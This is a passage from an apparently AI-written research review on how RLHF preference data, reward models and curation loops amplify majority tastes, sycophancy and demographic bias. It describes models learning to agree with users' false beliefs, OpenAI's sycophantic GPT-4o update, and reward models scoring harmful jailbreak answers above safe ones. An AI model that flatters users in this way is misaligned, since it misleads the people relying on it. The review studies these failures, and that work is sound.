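Slocum's team found some evidence of collapse in ordinary writing. They trained a small model on preference data and asked it for stories about a doctor and a close relative. It often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. The team suggests that slight preferences between synonyms could be amplified in the same way, which might explain why chatbots overuse certain words.

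### Counting preferences without their strength

When there are only two answers, the reward model gives the higher score to the one with more votes, but when there are three or more, the majority's favourite can score below another answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, an answer's average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each answer any score.

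Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Each row of the table gives the share of raters who prefer the row's answer to each of the others.

| Answer | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer X to it. Y might be a good compromise, since it is everyone's first or second choice. But it wins only because the comparison included Z, which nobody likes best. If the developer had compared only X and Y, X would have won. The choice of which answers to compare can therefore change the outcome even if the raters and their opinions stay the same.

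Borda counts also reward insincere voting. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 40% and X would win. A lone rater who doesn't know what others think has little chance of arranging this, but an organised group could.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan's team imagines a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of customers lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 units, mentioning the grant is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 units per person on average. But it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

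More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone. The order can be recovered when people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers. The Pell Grant violates this condition because people differ over it far more than over most information. The paper acknowledges that giving strong preferences more weight could give control to whoever holds the most extreme views.

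The same team shows that a hidden difference between judgements can affect a real reward model. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, combines comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful response with others in which they chose the less harmful one. The team tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness data did so for 3.7%, and one trained on both for 25.1%. The judgements here are grouped by the instructions raters received, not by the kind of person rating, but the reward model is given neither as input.

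### A bias that all groups share

Balancing the pool can't remove a bias that every group has. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* traces such a bias from raters to a trained model, using prompts in which the user holds a false belief. It considers pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, and averages the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. If a Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, agreeing responses receive a higher average reward than corrections when this average is positive, and a lower one when it is negative.

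A few corrections that raters overwhelmingly prefer can outweigh many slight preferences for flattery, so the average log-odds can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons overall. But its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores correction higher on average.

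Training then acts on the difference in reward. Suppose the reference model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer agreement in 55% of every type of mixed pair. With β = 0.1, the trained model agrees about 65% of the time. If the reference model had agreed only 0.1% of the time, the trained model would agree about 0.7% of the time. The same ratings are therefore much less likely to corrupt a model that already gives the right answer with confidence.

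In real reward models, rewards vary within each kind of response, and the difference in average reward determines whether sycophancy rises or falls only when optimisation is weak. Under stronger optimisation, a few agreeing responses with exceptionally high rewards can increase sycophancy even if agreeing responses score lower on average.

To see how common such gaps are, the paper's team generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The team then had a model write several responses and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more responses increased agreement on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

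This supports the step from reward to behaviour, though selecting responses by reward should favour what the reward favours anyway. The experiment began with finished reward models and collected no new ratings, so the step from raters to reward rests on the mathematics and on earlier evidence that people tend to prefer responses matching a user's views.

The paper also conjectures that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, since people may favour answers that share their own mistakes. Arena collects its votes this way, and so did PRISM. The study did not test this conjecture, but a developer could by giving the same answers to independent raters.

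Raters may also share biases that have nothing to do with agreement. Caoui estimates that Arena voters like a positive tone and strongly dislike tentative answers. That dislike isn't necessarily a mistake, since hesitation can be a sign of a weak answer, but a tentative answer is sometimes the accurate one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that stressful work may also push many raters' judgements in the same direction. The paper proposes tests for this effect but doesn't measure it. If the shift occurs, averaging wouldn't remove it, even if the raters all worked alone.

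### When pooling is the right choice

On questions with a right answer, pooling raters' answers can remove mistakes. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of seven raters is right 87% of the time, and the majority of fifteen is right 95% of the time. Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of these sizes, mostly with error rates between 15 and 40%. In most cases, simulated robots trained on the crowd's combined labels, weighted by each member's reliability, performed better than those trained on any single member's labels.

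Amplification is useful here too. If 62% of raters recognise the correct answer, a chatbot that gives it 99% of the time serves users better than one that gives it 62% of the time. The mathematics is the same as for the two groups with different tastes, but the minority's choice is an error, so there is no reason to preserve it.

This defence works only if raters are right more often than not. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because of a common misconception, the majority of fifteen raters is right 21% of the time.

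Majority preference is also a reasonable default when most people in each group prefer the same response. Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another prefer X. X then has a majority in any mix of the two groups, and at β = 0.1 the trained model writes X at least 98% of the time, so recruiting a more balanced pool would barely change the result. Some broad judgements may be like this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in Petrova's overall ranking and on each of the more specific qualities that raters judged, such as reasoning and communication style.

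Raters declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. So even when raters agree on the overall winner, a reward model trained only on those choices would learn mostly from qualities other than these, and might learn little about safety from ordinary conversations.

Developers often can't tell whether a disagreement reflects error or taste. Raters in HH-RLHF disagree about 37% of the time, and Slocum's team cites work that attributes much of this to random noise. If that is right, favouring the majority mostly removes noise. But Chhan's team points out that the dataset doesn't identify its raters, so developers can't check whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority.

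## Does repeated training on what users choose make early advantages compound?

In the comparisons described so far, developers train on people's judgements of a fixed set of answers. In a curation loop, they train each new version of a model on the outputs that users picked from the previous version. This loop can turn a modest preference into nearly uniform outputs, even if users never see each other's votes. It makes an accidental early lead permanent only under further conditions, most importantly that users come to like what they already see.

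### How picks change the next candidates

Suppose a model writes only two answers, X and Y, and offers each user two candidates drawn independently. The user picks one, and the next model writes X and Y in the proportions in which users picked them. If X has a share p of the output, a user sees two copies of X with probability p² and has to pick X. With probability 2p(1 − p) the user sees one of each, and 62% of users then pick X, as in the earlier pool of raters. X's next share is therefore

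p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)(0.62) = p + 2p(1 − p)(0.12).

Starting from 50%, X's share rises to 56, 62, 68, 73 and 78% over five rounds and passes 95% in the twelfth. Users' tastes don't change, but X keeps gaining because Y becomes rare among the candidates. After five rounds, 60% of users see two copies of X, and after twelve rounds 92% do. In the smaller group of that pool, where 80% prefer Y, the chance that an answer is the kind a user prefers falls from 50% to 23% by the twelfth round.

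If users were evenly split, the last term would be zero and X would keep its current share, just as the expected share stays constant in the Pólya urn. The loop therefore doesn't increase an option's share just because that option is ahead.

X also takes over from a low start. If the first model writes X only 10% of the time, X passes 50% in the tenth round and 95% in the twenty-second. Y's ninefold head start delays the outcome by ten rounds and then disappears. The loop therefore corrects an accidental lead, but it also exaggerates a real preference.

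Luck can still matter for rare answers. If the model writes X 1% of the time and developers train on only 100 picks, there is a 29% chance that none of the picks is X. A model that copied those picks exactly would never write X again, even though most users prefer X.

### Fixed preferences

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the general case. A user sees K candidates and picks each with a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model extended to more than two options. When K is very large, one round gives

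next share of x = current share of x × exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r).

After t rounds, each output's share is its starting share multiplied by exp(t × r(x)) and rescaled. Training against a reward model with a KL penalty gives the same formula, with β = 1/t. One round corresponds to β = 1 and ten rounds to β = 0.1, so a developer who trains only on users' picks is in effect weakening the KL penalty with each round.

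In the two-answer example, ten rounds with very many candidates would produce the same ratio of 134 to 1 that β = 0.1 gave earlier. With two candidates, the ratio after ten rounds is only about 13 to 1. A small K slows the process because no output's share can grow by more than a factor of K in one round.

For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

average of exp(r) next round ≥ average now + ((K − 1)/K) × variance of exp(r) / exp(r*),

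where r* is the highest reward the model can reach. Put exp(r) at 1 for Y and 1.63 for X, which reproduces the 62% preference. At equal shares, the formula guarantees that the average rises by at least 0.031, and it actually rises by 0.038. The gain depends on the variance, so the average keeps rising as long as some outputs are better liked than others. It stops when everything the model produces has the same reward, by which point the variety in reward is gone.

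Early advantages do survive among outputs that users like equally. Ferbach's team show that the final model keeps the top-rated outputs in their original proportions. If users like an answer equally well in British and American spelling, and the first model uses American spelling nine times as often, the final model will too.

Users rarely share one reward function. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) let a fraction of the choosers follow a different one. The first group's average reward still rises to its maximum if the two groups' rewards are positively correlated across the model's outputs. If the correlation is negative, the average reward is no longer guaranteed to reach its maximum and may fluctuate.

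Ferbach's team also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures and a program kept 2,500 of them, using an image classifier in place of users. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the model was producing almost only airplanes within ten rounds.

In a second experiment, which is more relevant to demographic skew, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class, so it was not designed to favour any class. The classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A preference for polished answers might similarly disadvantage a dialect that the model writes less well, even if no user objected to the dialect. This is conjecture, since the experiment involved no people. The paper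 warns that the people who curate such picture collections are mostly from rich Western countries, but it doesn't measure the effect on any group.

### When tastes follow the model

Wei and colleagues drop the assumption that users' preferences are fixed. In their setup, each output has features, such as its topic or tone, and users give each feature a weight. After every round, the weights move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's output. Wei and colleagues cite research in which people exposed to a biased AI writing assistant later shifted their opinions on the topic.

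In a simplified model, suppose 62% of users prefer X at first, but after each round that percentage moves a tenth of the way towards X's current share of the output. If X starts at 50% of the output, it passes 95% in the tenth round, two rounds sooner than with fixed preferences. If it starts at 10%, users get used to Y before X can catch up. X peaks at 14% after three rounds, when only 49% of users still prefer it, and is below 1% by the twelfth. The same initial preferences can therefore lead to opposite results, depending on X's share of the first model's output.

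Whether X wins depends on how fast preferences drift. If they move only a hundredth of the way each round, X wins even when it starts at 10%. Nobody knows which speed is more realistic for chatbots, and the speed may well differ between a taste for emojis and a political conviction.

We can call this lock-in if we judge by people's original tastes, since they are stuck with the answer they would have considered worse, but by the end their tastes have changed and they are getting what they want. The crowdfunding and music experiments could avoid this ambiguity by asking separate people who had seen no votes. If a model is widely used, there may be few people left who haven't been exposed to it.

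Wei and colleagues prove that an output takes over completely if, at the start, the model produces it often enough and users' weights are close enough to its features. If the outputs have no features in common, the proof requires a starting share above 87.5%, which is too large to call an early lead. Smaller leads can suffice, as in the example with X and Y, but the theorem doesn't establish how small they can be.

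Their experiments used classifiers as users and ran for 10 or 20 rounds:

| Model | Favoured kind of output | Result when training used only picks |
|---|---|---|
| Image model using flow matching | airplanes, about 10% at the start | over 95% by round 20 |
| Image model using diffusion | airplanes | 58 to 59% by round 10 |
| GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters | sports news | over 90% by round 10 |

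When the simulated users initially preferred cats, the flow-matching model ended up producing cats instead. Wei and colleagues describe this as lock-in that depends on the starting point, but the two runs differed in what users initially preferred, and each model ended up producing that class. Ferbach's fixed-preference theory predicts the same result. A better test of early luck would give users the same initial preferences and vary how often the first model produced each class.

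The simulated tastes were also extreme. In the main experiments, a user choosing between an obvious airplane and an obvious cat would have picked the airplane with odds of 148 to 1. When the researchers lowered the odds to 2.7 to 1, still a 73% preference, the classes stayed close to balanced. Even with extreme tastes, training moved more slowly than the mathematics implies. With many candidates and a classifier that was sure of every picture, airplanes should have jumped from 10% to about 94% in a single round, but they made up only 59% of the diffusion model's pictures after ten rounds, partly because the pictures got blurrier and the classifier became less sure of them.

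### How much outside data keeps the loop stable?

Developers seldom train on users' picks alone. They can mix in reference data, a fixed collection from outside the loop, such as human-made pictures or text. In the two-answer example with fixed preferences, if half of every round's training data is reference data split evenly between X and Y, X's share settles at 56% instead of approaching 100%. If only a tenth is reference data, it settles at 82%.

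Ferbach's team prove that the mixture keeps the model near its reference while raising the average reward. Their bound on the distance applies when picks make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates in each choice. In their experiment on classifier confidence, a mix with one-third picks kept the ten classes in roughly equal proportions, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

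Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data also erases the effect of early luck when preferences shift. The proof covers the worst case, so it requires far more reference data than the experiments needed. Even with the mild 2.7-to-1 preference, its condition holds only if picks make up less than 0.3% of the training data. In the experiments, the output stayed close to uniform for all 20 rounds with 10% picks, whether the simulated users began by preferring airplanes or cats. With 50% picks, airplanes levelled off at around half of the output.

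Reference data has its own skew, which carries over into the training loop. If half of the training data is reference data in which X appears only 10% of the time, X's share settles at 13%, although 62% of users prefer it. Adding reference data protects minority tastes only if they are well represented in it.

Developers can choose the reference data with this in mind. Wei's team aimed to keep each of four picture classes at 8% or more of the output, assuming that pictures of those classes cost more to collect. When evenly mixed reference data made up half of the training set, the four classes ended at 6 to 8% each, just under the target. Reference data weighted towards those classes kept them at 8 to 11% while making up a third of the training set, but the total cost was about 7% higher.

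In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on what any such design can achieve. In their model, a company first filters the outputs and the public then chooses among those that remain. No loop of this kind based on Bradley–Terry choices can preserve variety, give both parties equal influence and make the result independent of the starting point all at once. If reference data fixes the end state, the loop must therefore sacrifice either variety or equal influence, and whoever picks the data gains influence over the outcome.

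### Does training on its own output strengthen a language model's traits?

Most of these experiments used small image models. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a trait, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and trained each new generation on text written by the previous one.

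In two of their settings, the new model learned to imitate its predecessor's chat answers or documents, without anyone choosing among them. The traits mostly held steady or faded. In the document setting, they grew by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials, and small changes in the amount of data could turn growth into decline. This fits the formula for the two-answer loop, in which each answer's share stays the same if neither is preferred. Training a new model on its predecessor's text is therefore not enough to make early advantages compound.

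In the third setting, which added a preference, Roe's team used direct preference optimisation and always labelled the latest model's response as better than the original model's, as if users liked whatever was newest. Traits could grow reliably when each round continued from the previous model, in some runs until they reached an extreme, but they mostly didn't when each round restarted from the original model.

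The KL penalty is a plausible explanation. Roe's team measured it from the model that began each round. In the continuing version, that starting model changes every round, so small changes can add up to a large one. In the restarted version, the penalty always pulls towards the same model. Developers who update a chatbot by training the current version a little further are closer to the continuing version.

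As the traits strengthened, sentences became short and repetitive, and one model trained by imitation ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis. Real users would probably stop picking such answers well before that. The two-answer loop doesn't model this, because its users like X as much the hundredth time as the first. The experiment also assumes that users prefer newer output, so we can't learn from it how often real users do.

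### When several models share users or data

When more than one model is in use, picks made for one can also influence another. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) trained two image models side by side, one for simulated users who like warm colours and one for those who like cool colours. Each model's training data was half real pictures and half picks, some of which came from the other model's loop.

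The researchers then gave the warm model 2,000 extra picks per round. The extra picks brought it closer to its own users' taste when no more than 30% of its generated data came from the other loop, but pushed it further away when the share was larger. In that case, many of the picks reflected the wrong taste. With enough real data, the pair of models still settles into one stable state, but that state can be worse for some users than if developers had collected fewer picks.

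Users can also sort themselves between models, so that what a model has already learned affects who rates it. This makes the feedback loop more like crowdfunding. A model that gains an early following in one group gets more feedback from that group, learns its preferences and may attract still more of its members. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility for political parties in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*.

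In an earlier experiment with American participants, Grok appealed relatively more to Republicans and Claude to Democrats, and 71% of people went back to a model they had already favoured. To see what effect this sorting could have, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback based on Pew surveys. One copy's feedback came from a pool of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's came from a pool of 10% Democrats and 90% Republicans.

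The team then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies disagreed on 41% of them for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the three models, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. Some of this disagreement may be random, and the team didn't train any pairs on identical feedback to measure how much. But in all 15 runs, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback leaned further towards Democratic answers on average. With lighter training, the copies disagreed on only 3 to 4% of questions for two of the models.

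In a single run with an even smaller model, collecting feedback from 50 simulated users per question instead of 10 increased disagreement between the copies from 21% to 33%, although the users' views were no more extreme. When both copies learned from the whole population, disagreement fell from 32% to 4%. Pooling stops the copies from diverging, but the larger group can still outvote the smaller one.

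Törnberg and colleagues put their measurements into a computer model of users and AI systems, in which small initial differences attracted different audiences and then grew. This is the closest anyone has come to testing a group effect in the feedback loop, but the loop exists only in simulation. They haven't shown that real users notice such differences and switch because of them. A 90–10 split is also a deliberate stress test, much more extreme than any sorting they claim to have observed.

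### What companies have reported

Parts of the loop are easy to find in real products. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the public dataset JourneyDB consists of the ones users chose to enlarge. Ferbach and colleagues use JourneyDB as their main example of curated data, but they don't examine whether later models trained on it became less varied.

The best-documented case in a chatbot is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) explains that the company already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, but focused too much on short-term feedback in this update. In its longer account, OpenAI concludes that the new signal from ratings and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

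OpenAI used users' reactions both to train the update and to help decide whether to release it. It tried the new version on a small number of users, looking at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. The results were good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update on the basis of the user results.

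After the release, OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt and then withdrew the update. The kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem had given little warning of it. If OpenAI had relied on ratings alone, it might have kept the update and collected the next round of ratings on an even more flattering model.

That next round never happened, so the episode shows one cycle of feedback rather than compounding. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, which would be enough for a trait to build up, but it has not published measurements of sycophancy across those updates.

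Neither account breaks the ratings down by user group. OpenAI acknowledges that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, but it doesn't report who gave the ratings, whether some groups rewarded flattery more than others, or which users the update served worst. The theoretical papers don't answer these questions either, and Wei's team leave populations with several groups to future work. To find out whether the loop widens a demographic skew, a company would have to follow the same groups through several updates, recording each group's share of the feedback and its satisfaction with each new version.

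## Whose views do finished reward models favour, and is popularity the cause?

Finished reward models give scores that match some social groups' survey answers more closely than others', and several tests have found that the models favour gender stereotypes or score African American Language lower. Researchers know much less about the cause. Experiments show that the rater pool, the preference data and the pretrained language model can each bias the scores, but no published study appears to have isolated the effect of popularity weighting.

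### Comparing reward scores with survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew opinion surveys. It records how 60 groups of Americans answered, defined by age, income, religion and similar traits. Elle paired each question with each possible answer and had the reward model score every pair. To compare the scores with survey percentages, Elle converted them as follows:

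share of an answer = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the answers.

Suppose four answers run from "very good" to "very bad" and score 2, 1, 0 and 0, which gives them shares of 61, 22, 8 and 8%. If 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a group chose these answers, turning one set of percentages into the other would mean moving people an average of 0.36 steps along the scale. The largest possible distance is three steps, so the alignment on this question is 1 − 0.36/3 = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. Elle averaged this figure over all the questions. For PRISM, whose options have no natural order, Elle used a distance that ignores order.

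Reward models' alignment with people's answers varied more by model than by group. Measured against everyone in PRISM, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. Some of this range may come from the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score in the example by five keeps the answers in the same order, but raises the first answer's share to 99% and lowers the alignment to 0.67.

The order of the groups is more informative. The seven models came closest to the views of people from the American South with less formal education. They were relatively close to those of people with incomes under $30,000, and further from those of some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The rank correlation between two models' orderings of the groups averaged 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only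 0.30 for ethnic groups. On PRISM, the correlations for individual traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

For a trait with only two groups, two models either agree or disagree completely. The correlation of 0.43 for sex therefore means that six of the seven models align more closely with the same sex. Agreement at least this strong would happen by chance one time in eight. Three of the seven models come from the same project, OpenAssistant, so they aren't independent.

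We would expect a different order if reward models simply copied their raters' opinions. The volunteer pools we know about lean young and male, and PRISM's leans educated, yet the groups whose views were closest to the models' had less schooling. But raters mostly judge chatbot answers, few of which are about the subjects of opinion surveys.

The order could also arise without any learned opinion. A reward model that scores all four answers equally would give each a share of 25%. Its alignment would be 0.93 with a group that splits 30, 30, 20 and 20%, but only 0.65 with a group that splits 70, 20, 5 and 5%. Such a model is therefore closer to groups whose members disagree with one another. This might explain why people with extreme views, who probably agree more with one another, were further from every model. Comparing the groups with this equal-scoring model would show how much of the order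 this effect explains.

Elle also tried to steer the models towards particular groups by adding one of three kinds of prompt: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the group's defining trait with the answer filled in. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is the maximum), and most models matched a group better without any prompt.

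Prompting seems to work poorly for AI judges too. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that giving a language model a demographic profile tended to raise or lower all of its ratings of texts. Only 5 of 11 profiles shifted the ratings in the direction in which the real group differed from the average, about as many as expected by chance.

### Stereotypes and benchmark scores

Several reward models that look neutral on average favour some stereotypes and avoid others. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tests 27 models on stereotyping, safety and moral judgement, and examines in depth five that have 7 to 70 billion parameters and score well on RewardBench.

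One of the tests, StereoSet, offers two continuations of a short text, one that repeats a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Skywork-8B, one of the five, scored the stereotype higher in 51% of 2,123 pairs. But the figure was 64% for gender, 58% for occupations, 43% for race and 40% for religion. The religion result rests on only 78 pairs and could be due to chance. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the larger pool, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly avoided them.

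A second test, WinoGender, changes only the pronoun in sentences about people at work. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher 73% of the time, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher 65% of the time. ArmoRM-8B showed no clear preference on WinoGender but favoured gender stereotypes more than any of the other four models on StereoSet, so a developer who ran only WinoGender would have judged it unbiased.

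The wording of the prompt also affects the results. InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes in 59% of the StereoSet pairs, but in only 45% when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation. Under the original prompt, it also scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one 56% of the time. A reward model that strongly avoids stereotypes can therefore favour irrelevant text.

The table gives the rank correlation between RewardBench scores and each result, as a check on whether better reward models are less biased. It covers the 24 models with published scores and, separately, the 13 of them that are dedicated reward models. The other 11 are language models trained directly on preferences, which can also score answers.

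| Result | All 24 models | 13 reward models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on safety and moral questions | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

The correlations for race and religion are statistically significant, but the two for gender are not. The significant ones mostly reflect differences between families of pretrained models, such as Llama 3 and Mistral. Across the 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores did not avoid racial or religious stereotypes more than lower-scoring models in the same family. The pretrained model may therefore be a cause, though the families also differ in age, size and the preference data developers used with them.

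Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in an earlier study, *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. They had eight reward models score abstracts from eight academic fields and found that the two top-ranked models had the smallest gaps between fields. However, they divided each gap by the model's average score, so adding 10 to every score would change the resulting percentage without changing how the model ranks responses. Academic fields are also a poor substitute for demographic groups.

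### Is African American Language marked down?

The better answers in a preference dataset may often be written in the majority's dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models respond when only the dialect changes. They used software to rewrite 1,843 pairs of responses from RewardBench, along with their prompts, in African American Language. On the rewritten pairs, 17 reward models picked the better response 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. All 17 also gave higher average scores to the original responses, in what the paper calls White Mainstream English, than to the rewritten ones.

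The software's rewriting may partly explain the penalty for the dialect. Speakers of African American Language rated the respellings only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire's team also scored 2,365 texts by speakers of the dialect alongside versions that people had translated into White Mainstream English. Six models significantly favoured White Mainstream English and nine significantly favoured African American Language. The models scored these texts without a prompt, which is unusual for reward models. Still, the general penalty largely disappears when people write both versions, so I would treat it as unproven.

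### Raters and the way their votes are combined

Training on ratings from a different group of people can change the model, even when nobody sees a vote count. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

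The team then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, using direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White and Black raters' ratings differed by 4.7 points, and models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. These effects are modest, perhaps because people within each group also disagreed a good deal.

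Ali's team also compared ways of combining the ratings and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than keeping only the majority's verdict. This is relevant because majority voting is a literal form of popularity weighting, but the team measured overall toxicity, not how well the model served each group. The amount of data may also have contributed to the difference, since keeping only one rating per response cuts the total from 5,475 to 1,761.

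A reward model may fail to reflect a minority's view even when it is trained on every annotator's vote. In theory, a pair of responses that splits annotators 62–38 should get a much smaller score gap than a pair that splits them 90–10. Yet *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models gave contested pairs gaps similar to those for pairs with high agreement, even after training on all the annotators' labels.

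### AI-written labels

Many preference labels now come from language models instead of people. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes an early system that combined AI judgements of harmlessness with human judgements of helpfulness, and later systems in which language models both wrote and graded the answers. An AI judge working alone has no other raters to follow, but any bias it has can affect every label it produces.

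A bias matters here only if it differs between the two responses in a pair. The AI judges in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, for example, rated the politeness of texts at 0.38 on average, while people rated it at 0.58. Underrating every response by the same amount would not affect a judge's comparisons, but if it underrated one group's way of being polite more than another's, the reward model would learn the difference. A developer could measure this by collecting human and AI labels for the same pairs, training a reward model on each set, and comparing the results by group. None of the studies described here did so.

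### What the pretrained model contributes

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so some of its leanings may predate any preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to these words.

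To rule out differences in the preference data, the team trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between them narrowed during training and had mostly closed after about 100,000 preference pairs, but a similar gap remained between models based on Qwen and those based on the other two families. In another pair of reward models, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 preferences, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the original models' abilities.

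This is good evidence that reward models inherit values, but the study didn't test whether any demographic group fares worse as a result. It also used one-word answers, which are very different from what a chatbot normally writes.

Political leanings can also appear without preference votes. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They then used these models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of 12 combinations of model size and training data, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, even after the team removed the little political content it found in the training data. Three reward models trained on human preferences also favoured left-leaning statements.

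The source of this lean is unclear. It could come from pretraining, or from a link between truth and politics in the data that the team didn't detect, so a political skew in a reward model isn't by itself evidence that voters caused it.

### The closest thing to a direct test

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) compared reward models trained on public votes from four Reddit communities in SHP with others trained on blind comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They added a short statement such as "I am a woman." to the start of a response and checked whether the reward model then favoured it over the same response with a different statement or none.

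On legal advice from Reddit, a reward model based on Llama 2 favoured adding "I am a woman." over "I am a man." for 90% of responses, and "I am black." over "I am white." for 79%. Models trained on the other Reddit communities also favoured "I am a woman." On the Anthropic data, the models generally favoured responses with no added statement, and tended to favour "I am white." over "I am black."

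If public votes created a skew against women and Black people, we might expect the opposite pattern. But the two datasets differ in much more than whether voters could see a score. People wrote the Reddit comments, while a language model wrote the Anthropic responses, where "I am a woman." is out of place. The topics and raters also differ. The Reddit models favoured each of these statements over no statement, so they may partly have learned that people prefer advice from commenters who say something about themselves. A reward model that favours the words "I am a woman." also doesn't necessarily serve women well.

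Kumar's team concludes that the bias comes mainly from the preference data. The seven pretrained models they used favoured different statements before training on Reddit votes and similar ones afterwards. This seems to conflict with the persistent differences Christian and colleagues found. Both could be right if preference data overrides a model's pretrained leaning where the data carries a strong signal and largely preserves it where the signal is weak, but nobody has tested this explanation. Reddit comments contain plenty of self-description, whereas ordinary preference data may rarely bear on whether freedom is better than love.

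### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have trained one reward model on public votes and another on blind comparisons of the same material, then reported the results by demographic group. The claim that popularity weighting creates demographic skew in reward models is therefore untested.

Existing datasets make the test difficult. SHP has public votes but no information about who cast them. PRISM describes its raters in detail, but they didn't see one another's ratings. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include demographic information as detailed as PRISM's.

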